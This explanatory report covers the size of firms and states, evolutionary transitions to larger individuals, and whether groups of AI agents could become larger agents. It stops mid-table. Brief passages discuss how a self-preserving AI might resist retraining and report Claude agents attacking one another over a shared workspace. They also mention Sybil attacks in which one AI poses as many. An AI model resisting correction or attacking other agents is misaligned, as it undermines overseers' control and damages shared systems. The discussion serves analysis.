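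The British state, a larger agent, then took over the East India Company step by step. Parliament placed the company under supervision in 1773 and 1784 and ended its trade in 1833, and the Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after a major rebellion. The state gained the control that the company lost, and few Indians recovered any. British rule ended in 1947, when India and Pakistan became separate states. Within two centuries, control in Bengal had passed from a regional ruler to a company, then to an empire, and then to smaller states.

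Both cases involve upward shifts, but people lost some control for different reasons. City-dwellers could no longer leave because they had specialised, while Bengal lost its independence to an army. The company's case also shows that an upward shift can reverse within a few generations. Such a quick reversal would be hard to detect in the early archaeological record.

### Is society becoming an individual?

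Some biologists see the long growth of polities as the start of an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which people become parts of a larger individual, much as cells became parts of multicellular organisms. In a set of papers the Royal Society published in 2023, Carmel proposes that such a transition is under way, while Davison and Michod argue that human culture has already undergone one. Andersson and Czárán think that bands merged into tribes with distinct cultures more than half a million years ago, and that each tribe and its culture formed a new kind of individual. The set's editors call the field largely speculative.

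Stephen Stearns suggested in 2007 that humans may be stalled part way through an evolutionary transition from individual to group. In small groups, a person's success depended closely on the group's success, so cultural evolution favoured cooperation. Once people belonged to several overlapping groups, their loyalties divided and the pressure to cooperate weakened.

The biologist Daniel McShea is more doubtful. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023), he compares human societies with cells, bodies and colonies that have clearly made such a transition. He does not claim that humans have failed to make one, and he sets aside the possibility of an incomplete one. His comparison is therefore stronger evidence against a completed transition than against Carmel's claim that one has begun.

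McShea first argues that selection can act on a society only if it is distinct, meaning that its members are better connected with one another than with outsiders. Most people belong to a family, an employer and several associations with overlapping memberships, and McShea thinks this leaves most human groups weakly defined. The engineer who belongs to Samsung, a union and the South Korean state fits his description. But states may be better defined than clubs, since most people live, pay tax and go to court in only one. McShea calls his judgment impressionistic and suggests mapping people's interactions to measure how closed each group is. Until someone does so, weak boundaries are a strong reason not to treat clubs or professions as individuals, but it is uncertain whether the same reason applies to states.

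McShea's next reason is that, in his view, societies mostly last or grow, and most have never produced a daughter society. Things can succeed by lasting or growing, but only reproduction lets selection test many variants at once. When an aspen spreads across a hillside, a useful mutation in one stem spreads only as fast as that stem does. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* treats this as the decisive objection and cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who says that counting a group's population growth as reproduction is like calling a tree fitter because it has more cells.

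McShea argued that the history of societies differs from the origin of bodies. The evidence on war is compatible with this. It suggests that competition between polities helped to make them larger, but a conqueror that absorbs its neighbour grows without leaving offspring. Greek cities and European empires did found colonies, though far fewer than biological selection would need. Societies can also acquire complex institutions by copying a neighbour's law code or tax system, so they may not need to reproduce to become complex. Such copying explains how states improve, but it also makes their history less like the origin of bodies.

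In the division of labour, cells and many insects take on one role for life, often with a body suited to it, while people can change jobs. Human societies also have no equivalent of a queen or a line of reproductive cells, and Carmel agrees that reproductive specialisation has not appeared even in a society of billions. These facts support McShea. But being able to change jobs does not make people independent, since a firefighter who becomes a pianist still needs farmers to grow food. Carmel's claim about dependence therefore still holds, although McShea replies that people can physically survive alone in the wild, which none of our cells can do.

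McShea's last reason for doubting that a transition is in progress is that parts of a larger individual usually become simpler. Mitochondria lost most of their genes, and cells in a body have fewer internal structures than cells that live alone. People have lost no organs in a comparable way. Their brains may have shrunk slightly over the last few thousand years, but McShea does not consider this conclusive. This is the weakest of his four reasons. Twelve thousand years is fewer than 500 generations, and bodies might not have changed much in that time even if selection were acting on societies. McShea would also count lost behaviours as simplification, but a modern adult who cannot make a stone axe may be able to read and drive, and nobody has fully compared the behaviours people have lost with those they have gained.

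Carmel predicts that if a transition is under way, societies should regulate their members more, meet more of their basic needs and win a growing share of legal disputes with them, and climate should have less effect on population. These trends would be worth measuring, but they would not settle whether a transition is happening, because a richer state with more officials could produce all four without becoming an individual that selection acts on. Carmel also reads the frequent collapse of polities as a sign that the transition is at an embryonic stage. If growth supports the hypothesis and collapse shows only that the transition is early, it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis.

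The sceptics have the better case on the strict definition, which requires societies to reproduce as units. But a state, like Samsung, can be an agent without reproducing.

### How far the past can support a forecast

*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* counts six transitions in Carmel's account, the last being the tentative emergence of a global network. These six are a poor basis for calculating the chance that the next transition will also go upward, because Carmel recorded only increases. A standard rule for independent trials, (n + 1)/(n + 2), would give 7/8 however many empires had collapsed between the transitions. The transitions were not independent either, since most of the early record-breaking polities were in southwest Asia, and each could build on the farming, writing and administration of those before it.

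The Seshat sample is a better basis because it includes falls in scale and covers places with largely separate histories. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that scale and complexity sometimes decrease but appear to increase more often. Together with the tests of causes, this supports a conditional forecast. If polities compete by force and a new technology lets the larger ones feed more people or fight better, larger polities will probably appear over the following centuries.

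The Seshat data end in 1900, so events since then are an informal test of that forecast. Military technology and farm yields improved more in the twentieth century than ever before, but the number of states rose after 1945. One explanation is that nuclear weapons made conquest too dangerous, so better weapons no longer favoured larger states. Another is that military cooperation grew through alliances instead, such as NATO, which coordinate their members' armies without merging the states. Either explanation would be a reason to expect the old relationship between weapons and the size of states to change again.

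If war between polities was one of the main causes of their growth, that cause weakens as fewer rivals remain, which is a further difficulty for forecasts of a single world state. A world state would have no rivals at all, and since every polity in the historical record has had some, the record offers little evidence about whether a world state would hold together.

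## What sets the size of firms and states, and what AI changes

War helps explain why some states became so large, but something must have kept most states and firms much smaller. A larger organisation can share costs and coordinate more activities, but it has more trouble learning what its members know and getting them to do what it wants. Economists have modelled this trade-off in several ways, and AI could change both sides of it.

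### The cost of markets and the cost of managers

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why firms exist. Economists of his time described an economy that coordinates itself through prices. If one trade pays better than another, workers move into it until the difference disappears. Inside a firm, however, workers usually change departments because someone tells them to.

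Coase argued that firms exist because markets are costly to use. A buyer has to find out prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Longer-term contracts save some of this effort, but buyers often can't say in advance what they will need. An employment contract replaces many separate contracts and leaves those details open. The worker agrees to follow the employer's directions, within limits, for a wage.

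Managing also has costs. According to *The Firm the Market and the Law*, Coase expected two of these, overheads and mistakes by overloaded managers, to rise as a firm took on more work. Oliver Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, restates Coase's rule that a firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally would cost more than carrying it out on the market.

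Suppose a bakery has 1,000 tasks a year that it could manage itself or buy from outsiders. Each outside deal costs $54 in searching and haggling. Managing the first 100 tasks in-house costs $20 each, and each further 100 costs $10 more per task. The bakery should keep 400 tasks in-house, because the next 100 would cost $60 each to manage, more than the $54 for an outside deal.

| What a new technology does | Cost of an outside deal | Cost of managing each successive 100 tasks | Tasks kept in-house |
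|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $54 | $20, $30, $40, $50, $60… | 400 |
| Halves market costs | $27 | $20, $30, $40, $50, $60… | 100 |
| Halves management costs | $54 | $10, $15, $20, $25, $30… | 900 |
| Halves both | $27 | $10, $15, $20, $25, $30… | 400 |

The effect on the bakery's size depends on which cost falls more. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which he said would make firms smaller if it lowered the cost of using markets more than the cost of organizing work inside a firm.

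He also measured a firm's size by how many transactions it directs, not by its staff. By that measure, a bakery that replaces outside designers and bookkeepers with its own AI systems has grown, even if it hires nobody.

### Knowledge that is hard to pass upwards

Managers may also make mistakes because they lack knowledge that people elsewhere have. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) recount in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 against economists who thought a planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. He said that nobody could ever give the board all the information it needed. Much of that information is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A haulier knows which lorries are travelling half empty this week, and a shopkeeper knows what spare stock could cover an interruption in supplies. Some of this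 knowledge goes out of date before anyone can report it, and some is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't easily put it into words.

Prices let people benefit from such knowledge without having it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers on another continent use less tin without needing to know why.

The economist Herbert Simon stressed another limit: nobody could think through all the information even if it arrived. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second. Both limits apply inside firms, since a head office also allocates resources by instruction. But a firm faces a check that a planning board does not, because its owners can go back to buying what they need if its managers do worse than the market would.

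Like Bennett's case for delegation, Hayek's argument is weaker if the centre can know as much as the person on the spot.

### What gets lost between the top and the bottom

Information also changes as people pass it on. In an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version. The last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson argued in 1967 that orders and reports in a hierarchy suffer in the same way, and that this limits the size of firms. His model, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) set out in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, defines control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction is *a* at every level, the share that survives *h* hand-downs is

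A = aʰ

If 90 percent survives each hand-down, then 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, survives five. If 99 percent survives each one, 95 percent survives five.

The number of hand-downs depends on how many people each manager supervises. If every manager has ten subordinates, five hand-downs reach 100,000 workers. With five subordinates each, the firm would need eight. But managers with fewer subordinates can give each of them more attention, so less may be lost at each step.

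A simplified example shows how control loss can stop a firm from growing. Each worker costs $100,000 a year, including a share of the managers' pay, and would bring in $160,000 if they did exactly what the top manager intended. Work that does not serve those intentions brings in nothing.

| Hand-downs | Workers | Profit if 90% survives each | Profit if 99% survives each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | $17 million | $55 million |
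| 4 | 10,000 | $50 million | $537 million |
| 5 | 100,000 | loss of $552 million | $5.2 billion |

At 90 percent, the firm should stop at 10,000 workers. At 99 percent, it would still be profitable after ten hand-downs, which would reach ten billion workers, more than the world's population. In this model, a fairly small improvement in communication means that control loss no longer limits the firm's size in practice, and something else would have to stop its growth.

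In real hierarchies, unlike this one, a manager can send the same written order to everybody at once. People still misread written orders, but the errors no longer build up from level to level. Other economists have argued that control loss doesn't limit a firm's size if workers can't tell when a supervisor is watching them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this argument, saying that later work refuted it mathematically. They also use a simulation to argue that control eventually breaks down in every hierarchy, even in a stable environment, because managers stop getting the information they need to find out what is wrong.

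Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that many of the limits on firms come from human nature and need not apply to AI. Artificial agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to shirk. A firm could also run copies of one system in every branch, so nobody would have to relay orders from head office.

Copies of an AI system may all make the same mistake, whereas many mistakes cancel out when 1,000 branch managers misread an order in different ways. Hadfield and Koh also emphasise that nobody can be sure what goal a trained AI system is pursuing. If its goal differs from the one its owners intended, they may have poor control over it even when an order is handed down only once.

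### How large should a country be?

The size of states also depends on a tradeoff between the benefits of sharing a government and the difficulty of serving different people. In a 1997 model by the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore, people are spread evenly along a line, and each country has one government. A government costs the same to run whatever the country's population, so citizens of larger countries each pay less tax. But people who live further from the capital also have preferences further from the government's, so its policies suit them less well.

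Let *s* be a country's population, *k* the total cost of its government and *c* the loss to a citizen from each unit of distance. With the capital in the middle, distances range from zero to s/2 and average s/4. The average cost per citizen is therefore

k/s + cs/4

and is lowest when

s = 2√(k/c)

Suppose a government costs $4 billion a year, and each citizen loses the equivalent of $40 for every million people living between her and the capital.

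| Population | Tax per person | Average loss from distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $400 | $100 | $500 |
| 20 million | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| 40 million | $100 | $400 | $500 |

The best size is 20 million, but Alesina and Spolaore show that democratic decisions would lead to smaller countries. Everyone pays the same tax, so people near the borders get no compensation for a government that suits them badly. Democracy leads to the size that is best for people at the border, √(2k/c), or about 14 million in the example. Democracy should therefore increase the number of countries. Free trade should also increase it, because it lets a small country sell to a large market without being part of a large state.

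Both predictions fit the rise in the number of states after 1945, although the end of colonial empires would also explain much of it. The basic model leaves out war, and in real countries people who live close together may disagree more than people who live far apart.

AI could change either cost in this model. If software did much of a government's work and reduced the annual cost to $1 billion, the best size would fall to 10 million. If AI instead let one government tailor its services to each region, and reduced the loss from distance to $10, the best size would rise to 40 million. A country that needed huge data centres for its defence would have a higher fixed cost, which favours larger states. As with the bakery, the best size stays the same if AI reduces both costs by the same proportion.

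### The case that AI moves control to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to favour larger firms. Their model begins with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Contracts can't cover everything that matters, such as how hard a manager works to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. People therefore put in more effort when they would keep some of the benefit if the partnership failed, and how much they would keep depends on who owns the café. The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join.

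Leaving local knowledge aside, the best arrangement depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the share of that effort's ordinary value that she could get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

This comes from comparing the managers' incentives. A manager's return includes one-sixth of the value her effort creates in partnership with headquarters. Central ownership multiplies that sixth by λ. Local ownership leaves it unchanged but adds α/2, half of what she could earn alone. Central ownership therefore gives her a stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2. If she could get 20 percent of the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Headquarters always has a stronger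 incentive when it owns the cafés.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge. Suppose only the manager knows how to run her café, and she can't pass this knowledge on. The café is then useless to headquarters without her, so owning it gives headquarters no further reason to invest. The manager, however, invests less if she doesn't own the café, because she would have nothing to fall back on. Local ownership is therefore better, however valuable coordination is.

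AI changes this result by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can hold. A shopkeeper may once have been the only person who knew that a customer kept buying peppermint ice cream, but a retailer's headquarters can now find this in its sales records. Once headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, the earlier condition applies again.

AI also increases how much headquarters can process. If it can coordinate only K of its N cafés, and the cafés are alike, the condition becomes

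λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For example, a chain might have 100 cafés whose managers could each get 20 percent of the value alone. If headquarters can process only ten cafés, the condition guarantees that central ownership is better only when coordination makes effort at least 12 times as valuable. That threshold falls to 2.4 times if headquarters can process 50 cafés, and to 1.2 times if it can process all 100.

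Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They acknowledge that some decisions will stay local, because AI systems may handle rare situations badly for lack of data, a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and laws may require a human to decide. But they expect these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

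The change could also be sudden. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. In the model, as AI makes it cheaper to keep different capabilities in one firm and different markets come to need similar capabilities, the economy switches abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. If that model is right, a long period with little change in firm size would be weak evidence that AI will not make firms larger.

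### The case that markets replace managers

AI can also do the work that makes markets expensive to use. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them, all very cheaply. An agent could get quotes from dozens of suppliers at once. It could start negotiating over a holiday rental more than a year ahead, because its time costs so little.

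AI agents would also make some better ways of organising markets practical. Economists have known since 1962 how to match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The method requires everyone to rank their options, which is exhausting when there are thousands, but an AI agent could produce the ranking from a description of what its user wants.

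The bakery could then buy more of its bookkeeping, design and deliveries instead of employing people for them. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but they don't predict that firms will shrink overall. Easier transactions can also create new problems. If AI makes job applications effortless to write, employers may get so many that they struggle to find the right person. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.

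AI may also let small firms do tasks that once required the resources of a large company. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig with the example of a restaurant owner who uses AI to forecast demand, manage stock and analyse customers.

Firms have also often avoided contracting with outsiders for fear of losing valuable ideas, as Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs note in *Transformative AI and Firms*. If AI made it easy to discover a rival's ideas anyway, keeping work in-house would offer less protection, and firms would have less reason to avoid outside suppliers.

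### Which assumption decides between them?

The two arguments differ mainly over who will gain the knowledge that AI makes transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig focus on knowledge that moves from local managers to headquarters. Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters often has much of the tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while its local managers follow a manual. If AI gave franchisees that knowledge, they might no longer need the franchisor.

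Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move outwards, but still expect centralisation where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. In their model, a café manager who gains headquarters' skills has a higher α. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in the chain of 100 cafés, and headquarters can process them all, the value of coordination needed to guarantee central ownership an advantage rises from 1.2 to 1.8. AI could therefore favour independent cafés even if it gave headquarters unlimited processing power, provided it helped the managers enough.

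The outcome therefore depends on whether small firms will have AI about as capable and well informed as the AI in large firms. Goldfarb expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did, as long as several developers keep competing. He objects that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to expect otherwise.

Data may be such a reason. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a firm's AI agents could learn from their own work and pass each improvement to all the firm's other agents. A chain with 1,000 cafés would then learn from far more customers than an independent café could. Chatterji and colleagues note that what a machine learns is easy to transfer to other machines, even when nobody can put it into words. But whoever controls the machine can refuse to share what it has learned. A small firm that rents the same general model as a large rival would still lack the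 rival's data.

The café model also assumes that local managers can't work together without headquarters, so it leaves out the main way markets could replace headquarters. If AI agents made bargaining easy, 100 independent cafés could buy coffee jointly and share delivery vans. The model compares a centrally owned chain only with locally owned cafés that still coordinate through headquarters, so it can't show whether a chain would do better than a network of independent cafés.

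Online platforms combine features of both outcomes. Goldfarb's examples are Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provide logistics, payments and analytics to millions of small sellers who still make their own business decisions. But Shahidi and colleagues warn that AI agents supplied by a platform may steer users towards choices that benefit the platform. The result is nesting if sellers keep real choices over prices and products, but if the platform's ranking and agents effectively determine those choices, control has shifted upwards even though the sellers are still separate firms.

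Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite this as a sign that AI may increase concentration, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally represent radical decentralisation. Such a company would be tiny by number of employees but large by Coase's measure if it directed as many transactions as an ordinary company of that value. Chatterji and colleagues expect a lone founder to face competitors with the same AI, so the company might not last long.

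### What the evidence shows so far

Much of the evidence that technology centralises firms concerns older computers. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the company had taken decision-making out of the shops. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

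Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also collect figures on the growing share of large firms in the United States.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest firms' share of retail | Under 15% in the 1970s | Over 40% by 2025 |
| Single-location shops' share of retail sales and jobs | About half in 1977 | About a third in 2007 |
| Share of retail sales going to retailers with fewer than 100 employees | Over half in 1982 | About a quarter in 2017 |
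| Ten largest companies' share of stock-market value | About 19% in 2010 | About 38% in 2025 |

Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. A 2023 study by Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that firms that invested more in information technology grew more, mainly in sales rather than staff.

These trends are compatible with the centralisation argument, but they provide little evidence about AI's effects. The figures for small shops end before businesses could use today's language models, and stock-market values reflect what investors expect as well as what firms now do. Concentration also differs from centralisation within a firm, because a chain can buy its competitors and still let branch managers make decisions. *The Headless Firm* (2026) cites earlier research in which information technology led to decentralisation,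 and a model in which easier communication makes organisations flatter.

Newer studies provide more evidence about individuals than about firms. In a 2025 experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, people working alone with AI matched the performance of two-person teams without it on product-innovation tasks. This supports Goldfarb's claim that AI can replace some teamwork. But a team of two is much smaller than a department. All the participants also worked for the same large company, so the experiment could not show whether they would do as well outside it.

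Goldfarb also cites a survey finding that 40 percent of US adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by late 2024. This rapid adoption counts against the idea that only head offices will have AI, but it doesn't show that a small shop's AI is as useful as Walmart's, which can draw on sales records from thousands of stores.

It is too early to judge AI's effect on firm size from these figures. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still listed two basic tests as future work: whether firms that adopt AI become more centralised, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated. Firms may also need years to reorganise. Chatterji and colleagues note that new business systems have usually taken a long time to build, although AI agents might speed this up by doing some of the building.

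The effect on layers of management is especially hard to predict. In many organisations, junior staff handle routine problems and pass difficult ones up to people with more expertise. If AI can solve the difficult problems, firms may need fewer managers. In a model that Chatterji and colleagues describe, AI's effect depends on whether it can complete projects alone. AI that can do so raises total output more than AI that can only assist, but it mostly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only assists helps less knowledgeable people.

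Even reliable counts of managers would not show whether control had moved up or down within a firm. A chain that removed three layers of managers could have moved control down by letting branch staff set prices, or up by letting a central AI system set them. Researchers therefore need to record who can change a price, approve a purchase or hire someone without asking permission, and compare this before and after a firm adopts AI.

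## Groups of AI agents as possible larger agents

If a chain lets AI software set the prices in its 1,000 cafés, it may have put 1,000 agents in charge of prices or just one, depending on what counts as an agent. This question rarely comes up with people, because each person has one body and one memory. AI systems don't have a body or a memory in quite the same sense, which changes how they might combine into a larger agent and makes it harder to tell whether they have.

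### What copying changes

The core of a modern AI system is a *model*, a file of numbers called weights that developers adjust through training. Running the model on a task creates an *instance*, which has its own instructions and its own record of what it has read and done. One model can run as any number of instances at once, given enough computers.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, compares such systems with people. An operator can copy an instance exactly, including its memory, so one specialist can quickly become a thousand. The operator can also pause an instance and resume it later, or start several copies from the same state and give each a different plan to try. Instances can read several books in seconds and pass one another full records of what they have seen.

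Merging two branches of an agent that have had different experiences is harder than copying an agent. The branches can read each other's records. If they have the same weights, developers can also work out how training on each branch's experience would change those weights, then apply the average change to both. But Genewein and colleagues caution that an agent may not learn how to act from records of what others did. A log may record that a negotiator accepted a low price but not why, and a system trained on the log may start accepting low prices in general.

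Copying also disrupts some procedures that human groups rely on. If every member has one vote, a member that can make 1,000 copies of itself can outvote hundreds of others. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, lists such "Sybil attacks", in which one actor poses as many, among the problems of governing AI groups. Even when no one is cheating, copies add less information than the same number of independent members. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. Three copies of one such judge that always make the same mistakes are right only 80 percent of the time.

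### Which thing is the agent?

*The Pando Problem*, an online essay on AI individuality, is named after an aspen grove in Utah with around 47,000 trunks. The trunks look like separate trees but share one root system and the same genes, so a forester could count 47,000 trees or one. *The Pando Problem* points out that talk of an AI scheming or protecting its goals assumes we know which individual is doing so. A mountaineer's body and mind reach a summit together, so nobody asks which of them got there. In an AI system, however, the equivalents of body, memory and character can be separated.

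Suppose a retailer runs 1,000 instances of one model. Of these, 600 answer customers, 300 negotiate with suppliers and 100 check the others' work.

| What counts as an agent | Number of agents | What this count helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| An instance | 1,000 | What one negotiator will do, given what it has read today |
| A role | 3 | What will stay the same if the retailer switches to another model |
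| The model | 1 | Mistakes and habits that all the instances share |
| The whole system | 1 | What the retailer's software will do overall, if the roles fit together |

The last two rows both show one agent, but in different senses. The whole system contains the instances, as a firm contains its staff, so it could be a superagent. The model relates to the instances more as a play's script relates to its performances, and doesn't contain them.

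An AI that tried to preserve itself would act differently depending on what it identified with. A system that identified with a single running instance would try to keep its task from ending, while one that identified with its weights could let the task end but would resist retraining. Asking the system which of these it is gives weak evidence, because models trained on human text tend to answer as whatever kind of individual the question suggests.

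Another way to draw the boundary around an agent is to group AIs that are rewarded together in training. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes having the same model, sharing internal computation and sharing a reward. If developers reward two instances only for their combined success on a maths problem, training pushes each towards whatever helps the pair, even though they compute separately. Developers could even give Claude and GPT, which come from rival companies, a common aim by having them take turns at a task and rewarding them as a single player. They could also train two instances of the same model towards opposing aims.

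Instances of a model can share identical weights, much as a body's cells share identical genes, but this doesn't align their interests in the same way, because much of what an instance pursues comes from its instructions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told three groups of Claude agents to convert the same system into different programming languages. The agents came into conflict over their shared workspace and began attacking one another. It is more useful to describe them as rivals with conflicting orders than as a single agent fighting itself, even if they share a model. Their conflicting orders also explain why some agents stopped escalating once they learned what the others had been told to do.

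The number of distinct agents can also change over time. In *Questions about the Future of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks whether companies will keep using AI as "time-shares of intelligence" or will integrate it so closely that individual copies become distinct. A new copy can read all of a company's documents within minutes, so today one copy can replace another with little loss. If each copy built up months of separate experience with its own customers and colleagues, the company would have many distinct agents without anyone training a new model.

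### A company staffed entirely by AI

Patel has also imagined a firm in which every worker and manager is an AI. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he argues that people underestimate such firms because they think about how clever each AI will be. He expects the larger advantage to be that AIs "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved". Distilling a model means training a smaller, cheaper one to imitate it. A firm could put a copy of its best engineer on every team and use cheaper imitations for routine work. It could also copy the entire staff of a department that worked well, which human firms can't do.

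Genewein and colleagues suggest that a fully automated corporation could be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, with beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members. They discuss such groups as one of four routes from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI), alongside larger systems, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves AI. They define AGI as a system about as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. Their rough standard for ASI is that it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. On the multi-agent route, no member needs to be much more capable than a person.

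Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, there would be enough to run ten billion instances of an AI system for every one that can run today, more than the number of people alive. They stress that the trend may not last.

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways in which a population of AI agents might coordinate. In one, agents trade with each other, and prices and auctions direct their work. In the other, a centre plans for everyone, and an AI chief executive might talk to every employee directly instead of through layers of managers. They expect different situations to favour different arrangements.

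The multi-agent route also has limits. If the computing budget is fixed, a growing group eventually loses more to coordination than it gains. Human organisations benefit from specialists who know different things, but the specialists in today's AI groups are often one general model with different instructions. Much of the gain comes from working in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues treat how much more a group of near-identical models can achieve as an open question. A persuasive error could also spread from agent to agent, and faulty or hostile members could mislead the rest. All four routes face further limits: chips and energy may run short, laboratory experiments take time however fast the researchers think, and nobody has a good way to evaluate work that is better than any human's.

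Tomašev and others have suggested that general intelligence may first appear as a network of narrower systems. For example, one system might find the relevant tax law, another calculate the bill and a third write to the tax office, while a fourth decides which of them to use. The network might be able to do most of what a person can, although no single system in it could, so tests of individual models would not detect this ability.

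These arguments concern what groups could do, but a group can be very capable without being an agent. An economy of AI traders might allocate computing power better than any planner, but that would not give the economy goals, just as the market that enriched Samsung's workers did not aim to enrich them. An automated corporation is a better candidate because it would have a budget and a procedure for settling what to do. That case weakens if one AI chief executive makes all the decisions, because an observer could then predict the corporation from that executive's goals alone. Hyland and colleagues, who favour groups of deliberately limited specialists for safety, similarly warn that an all-powerful coordinator would recreate the single powerful system that such groups are meant to replace.

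### When adding agents helps

Patel also asks how large the "parallelization penalty" will be when several workers each see only part of a problem. Suppose, for example, that a job takes one agent 100 hours. Ten of those hours are steps that must be done in order, and any number of agents can share the other 90 equally. Each agent also adds six minutes of coordination to the total time. Ten agents would finish in 20 hours, 30 agents in 16 and 100 agents in about 21. A thousand agents would need 110 hours, longer than one agent working alone.

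Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* by comparing 260 configurations that differed in how the agents coordinated and how capable the model was. They kept the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. Otherwise, a group might do better only because it used more computing power.

An earlier version of the study, released in December 2025 with 180 configurations, found that the effect depended heavily on the task.

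| Task | How the agents worked | Result compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Under a coordinator | 80.9% better |
| Searching the web | By consulting one another | 9.2% better |
| Searching the web | Under a coordinator | 0.2% better |
| Planning a long sequence of steps | Any group arrangement | 39–70% worse |

In financial analysis, one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. In planning, however, each step depends on the ones before it, so dividing the work among agents brings little benefit, and messages between them use up part of a fixed budget. Errors grew about 17-fold when agents worked without checking one another, but only about fourfold under a coordinator. Using a group also tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45 percent of the tasks. Better models may still benefit from working in groups, because the same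 model may pass that threshold on easy tasks and fall well short of it on hard ones.

Groups of agents seem to do better when they can process more text. Anthropic found that a group led by its Claude Opus 4 model did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research questions. The group did particularly well on questions that required following several independent lines of inquiry. But Anthropic reported that groups typically process nearly four times as much text as a single agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes later work in which coordinated swarms found about as many security flaws as individual agents, after adjusting for the amount of text processed. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems* advises that most teams do not need several agents.

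Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that agents working together bring large gains only on tasks that can be split into parts needing little shared context. It says most economically important tasks can probably be split this way, but calls the true share an open problem.

If Epoch AI is right, AI groups perform best on tasks that don't require them to act like one agent. A thousand instances that each check a different contract can do a lot of work, but an observer can predict the results from what each instance does separately. Success on tasks that require the whole group to share one view of the problem would be better evidence of a larger agent, but a single AI often does those tasks better.

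### What a society of AI agents would need

Agents that pursue different goals could form a society instead of a single agent. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose that a valid society must have four properties:

- *Individualized objectives*: each agent has an interest of its own, or its user's, and can pursue it even against the interests of others or of the whole system. Agents may have the same kind of objective, as traders do who each want a profit.
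- *Rules and governance*: the platform sets what agents may do, what they can see, how disputes end and what happens to those who break the rules.
- *Autonomy*: the agents make most of the decisions themselves, although a user may give them a broad goal.
- *Scale and complexity*: a large population interacts over time and produces patterns that the individuals alone do not explain.

The requirement that each agent have its own objectives excludes many systems that people call multi-agent. If a planner, a programmer and a reviewer exist only to produce one piece of software, Lee and colleagues treat the team as the smallest unit that acts independently. In this report's terms, the three form one agent but not a society.

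By this standard, Lee and colleagues think that no valid society of AI agents exists yet.

| System | What it has | What it lacks or leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
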